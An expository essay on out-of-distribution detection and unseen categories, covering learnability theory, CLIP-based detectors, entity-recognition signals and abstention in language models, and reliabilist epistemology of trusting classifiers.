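The Mahalanobis score did best on the rare types, with an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for MSP. On the removed types, when the recordings came from new patients, all seven detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.58. The differences between the leading detectors were about as large as the variation between random divisions, so the study doesn't establish a ranking. When the threshold was strict enough that the best detector accepted only 10 per cent of recordings of rare seizures, it also rejected so many familiar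 recordings that the whole system correctly labelled just 26 per cent of the familiar ones.

The classifier was only moderately accurate, averaging between 55 and 74 per cent in the four rounds, and a better one might support better detection. Some test sets also had only three to five patients.

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues worry, with some evidence, that the detectors were partly responding to new patients instead of new types of seizure. When they removed generalised non-specific seizures from training, the energy score detected them with an AUROC of 0.60 in new patients, but only 0.51 in patients whose other seizures had been in the training data. The worry seems weaker for the rare types than they suggest, because the familiar test recordings also came from new patients. But only 17 patients had the rare types, and a detector could have responded to something else that set them apart.

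### What it would mean to learn detection

Better networks might improve all these numbers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study the more general question of whether any limit applies to every detector. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the kind of theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed for ordinary classification.

They consider a learning procedure that receives n labelled examples from a familiar source and none from the unfamiliar one. It must then choose a rule h that gives each input either a known label or the verdict "unfamiliar". If we count every mistake equally and a fraction α of future inputs is unfamiliar, the rule's risk is its overall error rate:

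R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

Here R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the error rate on unfamiliar ones. A pair of sources, one familiar and one unfamiliar, is a domain. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if a single procedure comes close to the best available rule in all of them. More precisely, there must be a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows, such that for every domain in the set and every α,

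average of [R_α(chosen rule) − lowest R_α of any available rule] ≤ ε(n)

The average is over the possible training samples. Under this definition, the procedure may make mistakes if the best available rule also makes them, but it has to work without information about α or the unfamiliar source.

No amount of data can make detection perfect when the two sources overlap. Suppose a fifth of dog photographs and a fifth of fox photographs are so blurred that nothing in them separates dogs from foxes, while the rest are clear. A rule that accepts the blurred photographs gets a fifth of the foxes wrong, and a rule that flags them gets a fifth of the dogs wrong.

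The better rule depends on how common foxes are. If they make up 1 per cent of the photographs, accepting the blurred ones gives an error rate of 0.002, and flagging them gives 0.198. If foxes make up 90 per cent, accepting gives 0.18 and flagging gives 0.02. The training data consist only of dogs in both cases, so adding more of them won't help determine which case applies. A procedure that chooses well in one case will therefore choose badly in the other.

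Fang and colleagues express the requirement as a "linear condition", which says that one rule must be able to do as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

In the example, the right-hand side is zero, because accepting everything makes no mistakes about dogs and flagging everything makes no mistakes about foxes. With α at 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.1, so the condition fails and detection isn't learnable. Since the set of all possible domains includes ones with overlap, they can prove that no procedure learns detection for that set unless the available rules all flag the same inputs. For ordinary classification, by contrast, the guarantees of Vapnik and Chervonenkis hold for any distribution.

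They prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. If foxes overlap with one group of dogs and wolves overlap with another, the ranking that best separates dogs from foxes isn't the one that best separates dogs from wolves. The procedure has to select a ranking before there is any indication of which animal will appear.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap

If no input can come from both the familiar and the unfamiliar source, as a sharp photograph of a fox could never be a photograph of a dog, then a perfect rule for telling them apart exists. Fang and colleagues show that, under some fairly mild conditions on the rules, no procedure can learn to find such a rule across the set of all non-overlapping domains. The rules must have a finite VC dimension, there must be no limit on how many inputs they can accept as familiar, and each input must be flagged by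 at least one rule. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is what makes learning possible in ordinary classification.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought such results too pessimistic, given that detectors often do reasonably well in tests. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a number of training examples fixed in advance is enough in every domain in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the procedure may collect as many examples as it needs in each domain, with no common limit, as long as it eventually stops. A user can still trust the result of a non-uniform procedure, but she can't know beforehand how many examples it will need.

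They also treat α as known. A procedure could then learn to accept the blurred photographs because foxes are rare, so detection can be learnable despite overlap. It would still be wrong about one photograph in 500, and all of those photographs would show foxes.

Even under this more generous definition, the absence of overlap isn't enough. Infinitely many non-overlapping domains fit any finite set of dog photographs, and in some of them unfamiliar inputs fall in the gaps between the training examples. A procedure that accepts inputs in the gaps will fail in those domains, while one that accepts only exact copies of its training examples will reject nearly every new dog. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no procedure can guarantee an average risk below α(1 − α) across all these domains. If a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.1 risk of a detector that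 accepts everything. The result also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a perfect rule could always be learned if the available rules were simple enough for ordinary classification.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

The impossibility results cover very large sets of domains, including ones that no camera will produce. Detection becomes learnable once the user can rule out enough of these domains. The table gives the main results of Garov and Chaudhuri for inputs described by two or more numbers.

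| What the user may assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | If the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two sources has a smooth density | Yes | If the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No | No |
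| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a density for the familiar source | Yes | No |

If the user knows the gap τ, meaning that no stranger lies within τ of a familiar input, she can accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. She will never accept a stranger, and she will flag fewer familiar inputs as her examples fill the familiar region. A nearest-neighbour detector does nearly the same thing, and Fang and colleagues note that such a detector will eventually succeed when there is a gap and the inputs lie in a bounded space.

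"Eventually" can mean a very long time. To cover a cube with sides of 10τ, she needs more than 5ⁿ balls of radius τ, where n is the number of dimensions. 5ⁿ is 25 when n is 2, and it has over 350 digits when n is 512, a modest length for a feature list. Real photographs probably occupy a tiny part of such a cube, which would greatly reduce the number of balls needed, but the theorem does not assume this or provide an estimate of the reduction.

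Suppose the density of foxes is smooth, meaning it cannot jump, and is zero wherever dogs occur. It must then be close to zero just outside that region, so few foxes look almost exactly like a dog. The user can therefore accept inputs very close to her training examples at little risk. But she has to know how quickly the density of foxes can change, and she can't learn that from photographs of dogs.

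A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region of familiar inputs is convex, the user can accept every input that lies between training examples. Convexity alone is not enough, because the familiar inputs might lie almost entirely on the region's edge. If they lie on a circle, for example, a polygon with corners at any finite number of them misses the rest. Requiring the inputs to have a probability density removes this problem, since the edge then has zero probability. But convexity is a doubtful assumption for dogs. With the training set of chihuahuas and wolfhounds, the convex rule accepts any fox that lands between the two clusters.

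Fang and colleagues also prove that suitable neural networks can learn detection when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet the second condition, but the guarantee has little practical use because it may require seeing a good share of all possible pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. Their more useful result covers a finite list of possible familiar sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each source on the list, a single rule can come as close as desired to the best possible performance both on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. They describe the case where unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones as an open question.

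Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and test collections have properties of this kind. That would fit the results for the colon-tissue detectors, which easily rejected digits and X-rays once they used suitable features but failed to flag many slides of unfamiliar tissue. If they are right, success on one collection is weak evidence about another, since the second may lack the property that made the first easy.

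### When the detector meets a different kind of stranger

A detector has its own reliability statistics. The user can set its false-alarm rate with held-out photographs of cats and dogs, but its detection rate for photographs of other things depends on which things the testers chose.

Li and colleagues report how many unfamiliar pictures a standard ImageNet network accepted when using the maximum logit score to detect them. The table adds the credence that an input is unfamiliar after the detector flags or passes it, starting from a prior of 0.1.

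| Unfamiliar collection | Share accepted | Credence after a flag | Credence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 80% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| iNaturalist | 70% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Textures | 54% | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The network, detector and threshold are the same in every row. To use the table for a new input, she would have to know which row fits the kind of unfamiliar input she might be facing, and perhaps none does. The figures also depend on the classifier's training data. In the seizure study, the best AUROC for the same four rare types was 0.78 when the training data lacked generalised non-specific seizures, but the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 when it lacked tonic-clonic seizures.

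The share of foxes that the detector flags, d, plays the same role for the detector as q did for the classifier. A flag multiplies the odds of a fox over a familiar animal by d/0.05, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/0.95. If d is 0.05, a flag provides no information. If d could be anything from 0 to 1, a flag could multiply the odds by anything from 0 to 20. If she starts with a credence of 0.1 that the animal is a fox, and there are no other strangers about, a flag could move her credence to anywhere between 0 and 0.69.

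If she built a second detector to check whether an input resembles the strangers the makers used to test the first, she would need to know how often the second detector misses other kinds of strangers, and a third detector would raise the same difficulty. Erlygin and colleagues provide a practical example of a second level, a score that estimates whether a face-recognition system's decision to accept or reject someone is wrong. It often ranks doubtful decisions better than earlier scores did. But it relies on the assumptions about unknown faces described earlier and on weights for its four components, which they tune on validation data, so a new kind of stranger could make it unreliable too.

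Testing on many unseen categories helps, provided they are a fair sample of the categories that will turn up later. The sample size that matters is the number of categories, because researchers learn almost nothing about foxes from a thousand more photographs of badgers. If someone draws four unseen categories at random and measures the detector's catch rate for each, Hoeffding's bound gives a 95 per cent margin of about 68 percentage points around their average, which rules out very little. With 100 categories the margin is about 14 points. Even then, the detector could have a high average and always miss one category. Researchers also usually choose their test collections for convenience instead of drawing them at random.

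Sampling the actual source is more direct. In the wood, 40 of the zoologist's 200 photographs showed neither a cat nor a dog. If the detector flags 30 of them, its catch rate for that mix of animals is about 0.75, with a margin of about 21 points. This estimate gives the user a reason to trust the detector in that wood while the mix stays the same. It provides no separate figure for a species the camera has not yet photographed.

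## Do models trained on very broad data still meet unseen categories?

The cat-dog classifier handles foxes poorly partly because its makers trained it only on cats and dogs. Many recent models learn from pictures and text from across the internet. Almost any animal that a woodland camera might photograph has probably appeared in their training data, often with its name, so such a model may seem to have no unseen categories left.

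An unseen category has neither training examples nor a label of its own, but with very broad training, a category can have one without the other. Nobody can list everything in an internet-sized collection, so a user can rarely tell whether it contained a given species. Some of these models also let the user write the labels in ordinary words after training. If she writes only "cat" and "dog", a fox has no label even if the training data included many foxes. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the problem by the query set, the list of labels the user supplies, rather than by the training data.

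### Matching pictures to words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. As *NegRefine* (2025) explains, CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on many captioned pictures brought each picture's list close to its caption's list. A user can then classify a new picture without supplying any training pictures. She puts each label into a sentence such as "This is a dog", and CLIP returns the label whose sentence has the list closest to the picture's.

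The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities can serve as logits once they are multiplied by a constant, often 100. If a fox photograph has logits of 22 for "dog" and 19 for "cat", softmax gives "dog" a confidence of 0.95. A detector called MCM flags pictures whose highest softmax value is low, as MSP does for an ordinary classifier, so it would miss this fox because 0.95 is high.

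Miller and colleagues tested six vision-language models, including CLIP, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They showed each model every picture twice, once with all 1,000 labels to choose from and once with the correct label removed. Every answer in the second round had to be wrong, so they could test whether the models' confidence separated these forced errors from the correct answers in the first round.

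It did this poorly. With the threshold set to keep 95 per cent of a model's correct answers, only 46 to 58 per cent of the accepted answers were correct, even using the better confidence measures. Those percentages depend on the mix, since there were 50,000 forced errors and only 31,000 to 39,000 correct answers, but one can calculate from them that the threshold let through about 69 per cent of the forced errors for CLIP and 53 per cent for the best model. CLIP labelled 62 per cent of the pictures correctly when the right word was available, so in most cases it had learned enough to name the object, and it failed in the second round because the name wasn't on the list.

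To reduce forced errors, Miller and colleagues added categories from WordNet, a large database of English words, choosing ones that were related to ImageNet's but not too closely. Both accuracy and the detection of forced errors got worse as the list grew. They also added 2,500 nonsense words such as "braxl", so that a model could reject a picture by matching it to one of them. This cut the number of forced errors by a model called ImageBind from 50,000 to about 23,000. It also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 77 to 68 per cent, because ImageBind matched thousands of those to nonsense words too.

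### Words for things that are not on the list

Later detectors choose their extra words more carefully and use them only to reject pictures, not to name them. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced NegLabel, which takes thousands of words from WordNet that are far in meaning from all the known labels. These are its negative labels. If h(x, y) is the scaled similarity between picture x and label y, the score is

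S(x) = Σ_known exp(h(x, y)) / [Σ_known exp(h(x, y)) + Σ_negative exp(h(x, y))]

and the detector flags pictures with a low score. (In practice it divides the negative labels into groups and averages the scores, which reduces the effect of chance matches.)

For the fox picture, with similarities of 22 to "dog" and 19 to "cat", adding the negative label "teapot" with a similarity of 12 leaves the score above 0.999. Adding "wolf" with 23 instead would lower it to 0.28, and "fox" with 26 would lower it to 0.02. So the list needs a word that fits the picture at least about as well as "dog" does, even if it isn't the exact word. But NegLabel's selection rule avoids words close to "dog" because they would also match pictures of dogs, so it is likely to leave out "fox" and "wolf", the words that would help here.

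Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, argue that distance in meaning is an unreliable filter, and that some supposedly negative labels really describe known categories. They take representative words from WordNet without removing the related ones and correct for these afterwards. If a share τ of the words are related to known labels, then

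average over true negatives = [average over all words − τ × average over related words] / (1 − τ)

where each average is of exp(h(x, y)). They approximate the related words by slightly disturbing the numbers for the known labels. But τ has to come from somewhere, and since estimating it would require labelled data, they simply set it to 0.5.

Their method has an average FPR@95 of 22.4 per cent on the usual test, which takes ImageNet's categories as the known ones and adds four collections of unfamiliar pictures. The average is 25.4 per cent for NegLabel and 43.9 per cent for MCM. They call their result the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out three methods with lower figures. One of these is SynOOD, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. SynOOD generates difficult unfamiliar pictures for training.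 A language model that can process images lists the background objects in a familiar picture, such as the bamboo and the railing around a panda, and an image generator repaints the picture until those objects replace the panda. Training on the repainted pictures brings the average down to 14.3 per cent.

Li, Jiang and colleagues also report results on another benchmark, which groups unfamiliar pictures by whether they are near to or far from ImageNet's categories. The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that each detector accepted (FPR@95).

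| Detector | Four usual collections | Far collections | Near collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 44% | 69% | 81% |
| NegLabel | 25% | 26% | 75% |
| SynOOD | 14% | 17% | 72% |

Nearly all the progress is in detecting inputs that are very different from the trained categories. On datasets closer to those categories, SynOOD, which uses CLIP, had an AUROC of 0.78, while four detectors that used networks trained directly on ImageNet scored between 0.79 and 0.82. CLIP's much broader training gave SynOOD no advantage on these closer datasets.

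NegLabel's results also depend heavily on its word list. Peng and colleagues repeated its test with the same CLIP model and pictures, but replaced WordNet with a list of common English words. The FPR@95 rose from 1.9 to 65.4 per cent on iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of living species, and from 44 to 68 per cent on Textures, but hardly changed on two collections of scenes. They don't explain the pattern, but it is probably because everyday vocabulary covers kitchens and beaches but few beetles or wildflowers. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 that a picture shows an unfamiliar species should lower it to about 0.002 if the detector accepts the picture using the WordNet list, but only to 0.07 if it does so using the common words.

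Another method, EOE, asks a language model to propose the missing labels. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes using EOE with two kinds of request, one for broad subject areas and one for specific things that resemble the known categories. A language model asked what people might confuse with a dog would probably mention foxes, but it can't name an animal that nobody has described.

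### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model can answer "I don't know" because it writes its answer one word or fragment of a word at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list. It therefore always has an acceptable response to a question about a person who never appeared in its training data, whereas the cat-dog classifier had no correct label for the fox. The model may still invent a birthplace for that person.

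Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked small language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. These labels are based on the model's answers, so a lucky guess could put a name in the wrong group.

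They then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks such a list down into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each with its own strength. For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues calculated

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

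and picked the direction whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest. They used the reverse subtraction to find a direction for known names. The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the unknown-name direction was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name direction was active for Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine". Both directions also responded as expected to 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, although some of the titles may have been in the data anyway.

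A direction that merely accompanies unfamiliar names might play no part in the answer. To test this, the experimenters changed its strength while the model was working:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

where α sets the size of the change. They used the version of the model trained for conversation, which sometimes refuses questions for lack of information, and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost all of them. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model so that no part of it could write to that direction, refusals became much rarer.

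Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent an answer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, while the altered one made up facts about him. Attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, are part of the explanation. Some of them collect facts from a name for use in the answer, and these attended less to the name when the unknown-name direction was strong and more when the known-name direction was strong.

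These experiments are good evidence that the directions influence refusal, at least in small models, though the effects were weaker in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma and in Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments don't show that the signal is accurate enough to prevent invented answers in ordinary use. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. In another small model, they found a direction that separated correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73, which would leave many mistakes unflagged.

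A model may also recognize a name without having the particular fact it is asked for. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which signals for known names suppressed the model's default refusal. On this account, a name that appeared often in the training data could switch off the refusal even when the model had no information about, for example, the person's birthplace, and the model would then produce a plausible answer. In the post's own experiment, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and altering its known-name signals still affected this false answer. A model can therefore recognize a name even when the facts it associates with that name are wrong. These results leave open whether such signals represent a name as known.

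### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions that call for abstention, or declining to give a definite answer. Some questions had no known answer, while others left out necessary details, rested on a false premise, asked for a subjective judgement or depended on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training to reason through problems before answering made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, which this training usually focuses on.

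The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to current ones. Besides unfamiliar subjects, the test covers questions that may contain only familiar words but omit a detail needed to answer them, such as how long a journey takes when the destination isn't named.

Other work suggests that a model may fail to abstain even when its internal representations indicate that a question can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between its internal representation of whether a question has an answer and its tendency to abstain. These cases differ from domain feature collapse,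 in which training lets a network discard the information a detector would need, because some of the information survives but doesn't control the answer.

The way people score language models may help to explain this. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models keep giving false answers because common tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that always guesses. If each wrong answer costs three points instead, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

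p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

The argument is sound about incentives, and it would help explain the effect of reasoning training if that training rewarded correct final answers and gave nothing for abstaining. But changing the score would solve only part of the problem, because a model can follow the stricter rule only if its estimate of p is right for unfamiliar questions. If it is 90% confident in Wilson Brown's invented birthplace, it should answer under both rules. A developer could check its calibration on questions about real players, but the result might not hold for names that appear nowhere in the training data.

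### A change of form

Broad training has not removed the problem of unseen categories, but has mainly changed its form. The best evidence is the experiment with missing labels, in which models made confident errors about objects they could name when the right word was among the available labels. Training on more pictures of those objects would not have added the missing label. The experiments on unfamiliar names and unsolvable problems suggest the same for language models, which often failed to give an acceptable response that was available, even when their internal states showed some sign that it was needed.

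The older form of the problem also persists for unfamiliar things that closely resemble familiar ones. Detectors based on CLIP improved least on these cases, and Li, Lu and colleagues found only slow gains on them as networks grew. Such cases are not necessarily rare. Foxes are common, and whether they belong to this group depends on the user having chosen "dog" as a label.

Some categories can't be in any training collection because they are private or don't exist yet. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang et al., 2026) studies assistants that are meant to learn about a user's own belongings during conversation, such as her blue cup or a puppy called Timi. The model has learned about puppies in general, but it has to decide whether the puppy in today's photograph is Timi or a new one. Mistaking a new puppy for Timi adds false information to Timi's record, while mistaking Timi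 for a new puppy splits Timi's history between two records. The proposed method compares each newly shown object with stored descriptions and gives recent ones more weight, because a puppy's appearance changes.

The freedom to write new labels also affects which reliability statistics apply. CLIP's accuracy of 62 per cent on ImageNet was measured with a particular list of 1,000 labels. Someone who types "cat", "dog" and "fox" has made a new closed-set classifier, and nobody has filled in its confusion table. She can do that with labelled photographs of the three animals, which is far easier than training a new network, but the table still won't have a row for a badger.

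## Does a good track record justify believing a classifier?

People who use a classifier every day often believe its answers because it has usually been right, without calculating from priors and likelihoods. Process reliabilism is the main philosophical defence of this habit. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) aimed to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms that already presuppose justification, such as "has good grounds" or "knows".

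Goldman began by rejecting some older accounts of justified belief, which he thought failed because they ignore what causes the belief. One held that a belief is justified if the person is psychologically unable to doubt it. But during the Watergate scandal, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon, and that wouldn't justify his trust. Another held that a belief is justified if nobody could hold it falsely. Goldman imagines a man called Humperdink, whose incompetent logic teacher has told him that any statement offering at least forty alternatives is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to a statement with forty alternatives, one of which is "I exist". Nobody could believe the whole statement falsely, because anyone who believes it must exist, but Humperdink hasn't noticed this and relies only on his teacher's rule, so his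 belief is unjustified.

### Process reliabilism

On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it was caused by a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists perception, memory and good reasoning as examples, in contrast with guesswork and wishful thinking. The required share of true beliefs is vague, but it is well above half and below 100 per cent. Inference needs a second principle, because good reasoning from bad premises leads to bad conclusions. Suppose someone reads "dog" on a screen and concludes that the animal is a dog. Her conclusion is justified if she justifiably believes that the screen shows "dog" and if such inferences usually lead from true premises to true conclusions.

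Goldman leaves open whether a person with a justified belief knows that it is justified or can explain why. This is much of the theory's appeal. A small child can be justified in believing that her mother is in the room without knowing how vision works or how often it goes wrong.

On this view, the process's actual reliability justifies the belief, and published reliability statistics are only evidence of that reliability. Someone could therefore be justified in believing the classifier without ever having seen its confusion table. She might not be justified, even after studying an excellent table, if the classifier does much worse where she uses it.

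A reliable process sometimes produces false beliefs, and these are justified too. So if a single fox gets into a shelter that otherwise takes only cats and dogs, a worker who trusts the label may be justified in believing that the fox is a dog. In a wood full of foxes, the same inference would often lead to false beliefs and might justify none of them. Whether the process counts as reliable depends on how we describe it. It may be reliable if described as "believing the classifier", but never if described as "believing the classifier about foxes". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Stefan Buijsman has proposed a solution to it.

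Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think he does. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, and many people would say the same about someone who believed a program's labels with no idea whether it worked. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs using mental lists of processes they have learned to approve or disapprove of, and that clairvoyance resembles the disapproved ones. This explains why people would consider Norman's belief unjustified, but it doesn't establish that they are right.

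Reliabilists also need to explain how new evidence can undermine a belief. For example, Alice sees a red vase and believes it is red, but then a friend tells her it is a white vase under red light. Goldman proposed, roughly, that a belief loses its justification if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. The woman with the fox photograph may have such a process, because she can look at the photograph herself. If she can recognise a fox, she isn't justified in believing "dog", however good the classifier is. An OOD detector might also count as such a process, but only if it is reliable and would flag this particular fox.

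Goldman's proposal has counterexamples. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) instead defends the view that justification depends on whether similar beliefs are or would be true, where what counts as "similar" can vary with the case. This view still faces a harder problem, because it wrongly implies that an otherwise unjustified belief is justified when someone learns excellent evidence for it but ignores that evidence.

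The way someone compiles a track record matters too. In a case by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, without ever checking the tank. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. One diagnosis is that her investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge. Someone makes the same mistake if they accept a classifier's label "dog" for each fox and record it as another correct answer.

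### Computational reliabilism

Someone could check a fuel gauge against the tank, but there may be no quick way to check a scientific program's answer, and nobody may be able to follow how the program reached it. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán argues that people can still be justified in believing such a program if they can identify enough signs of its reliability, which he calls reliability indicators. These concern how people built, tested and used the program, so applying them doesn't require explaining its internal calculations.

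One group of indicators is technical, and includes validation against real data and a history of success with the same methods. But Durán denies that good test results are enough to justify belief. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUROC of 0.954. (Durán treats this as about 95 per cent accuracy, but AUROC measures ranking, not accuracy.) When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it hadn't merely memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal from their facial traits, however high the score.

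Durán's reason comes from a second group of indicators, which concern scientific practice. Experts should have helped choose the data and categories, and the program should either incorporate accepted scientific knowledge or have its output checked against it. Wu and Zhang's network had no connection with any accepted theory of crime, and Durán points out that "criminal" is a social category that depends on law. By contrast, BenevolentAI, a system that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, drew on known relations between genes, diseases and drugs.

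The remaining indicators are social. Other scientists objected that baricitinib might leave some patients vulnerable to other infections, and the debate helped settle how much evidence the suggestion needed. Durán accepts that all these indicators come in degrees and may change, but he doesn't say how to weigh them when they conflict. They work better as a list of things to investigate than as a decisive test.

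Durán's reliabilism also differs from Goldman's more than the shared name suggests. For Durán, a reliable program tends to produce results with "scientific value", such as agreement with accepted science, and he deliberately says little about truth. Goldman's original theory would apparently have justified believing Wu and Zhang's network if it had kept identifying convicted people correctly.

Durán stresses that a program may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement. The cat-dog classifier could likewise pass every check at the shelter but fail in the wood, where any zoologist would point out that its labels omit foxes. For the lone fox at the shelter, most of the indicators would be misleading, because they concern the program and its usual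 setting. Only a check on the particular answer would help, such as a worker noticing that this "dog" smelled and behaved unlike one.

### Could the belief easily have been wrong?

Some philosophers think that trusting a classifier requires more than justification. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A person can have a justified true belief without knowledge, for example if she reads the right time from a clock that stopped twelve hours ago. Vandenburgh compares some uses of classifiers to a legal puzzle in which one company runs 80 per cent of a city's buses. That figure makes it likely that one of the company's buses caused a given crash, but nobody can know from it that one did.

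His main example is a program that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, and the program partly relied on an irrelevant difference between them, the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It might therefore be right most of the time for a bad reason. Researchers tested this by pairing healthy lungs with backgrounds taken from infected patients' X-rays, and the program did worse on these altered images.

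Vandenburgh makes the requirement more precise with the safety condition, which says roughly that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in believing it. More formally, the belief must be true in all the nearby possible situations in which she would hold it. A method that is right 95 per cent of the time overall can still fail this condition in particular cases where it could easily go wrong.

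One of Vandenburgh's cases closely resembles the fox example. Suppose a COVID-19 detector mistakes another disease, SARS, for COVID-19. Where SARS is very rare, the detector can still provide knowledge. Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct COVID-19 diagnoses don't provide knowledge, because the patients it diagnosed could easily have had SARS instead.

So in a wood with many foxes that the classifier labels "dog", its users don't know that an animal is a dog even when it is. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if its probability is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the classifier calls every fox "dog". If foxes are 1 per cent of the animals, an animal labelled "dog" has a 0.02 probability of being a fox, which is below the threshold. If they are 10 per cent, the probability is 0.18, and users can't know that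 the animal is a dog. These are the earlier calculations with e and q, so the closed test can't show whether the probability is above the threshold.

The threshold also has to be fairly generous, because even with no foxes, one in twenty "dog" reports is about a cat when cats and dogs are equally common. With a threshold of 0.01, nobody could learn from this classifier that an animal is a dog. Vandenburgh demands robustness only to changes that users should expect where they use the program. A user who thinks that acting on a label requires only justified belief, not knowledge, could reject his standard altogether.

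### Adler's widgets

In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, Adler (2005) argues that a process can have a very high ratio of true to false beliefs without justifying outright belief. In one example, a factory is known to make exactly one defective widget in every thousand. Smith stamps each widget "OK" while playing a video game and is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector, but human error and interference give her an error rate of 3 in 1,000 for good and defective widgets alike.

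Smith has the better truth ratio, but Adler thinks that only Jones can know that a widget is OK, or be justified in simply believing it. Smith should say that he is almost sure. Adler's reason is that Jones is merely fallible. She could get every widget right, and when she makes a mistake, something has interfered with a sound method. Smith's method guarantees that he will be wrong about one widget in each thousand.

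Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, replies that many lottery puzzles, including the earlier one about high credence and outright belief, affect every theory of belief, not just reliabilism. Many philosophers also accept that a person can be justified in believing her ticket will lose, even though she doesn't know it.

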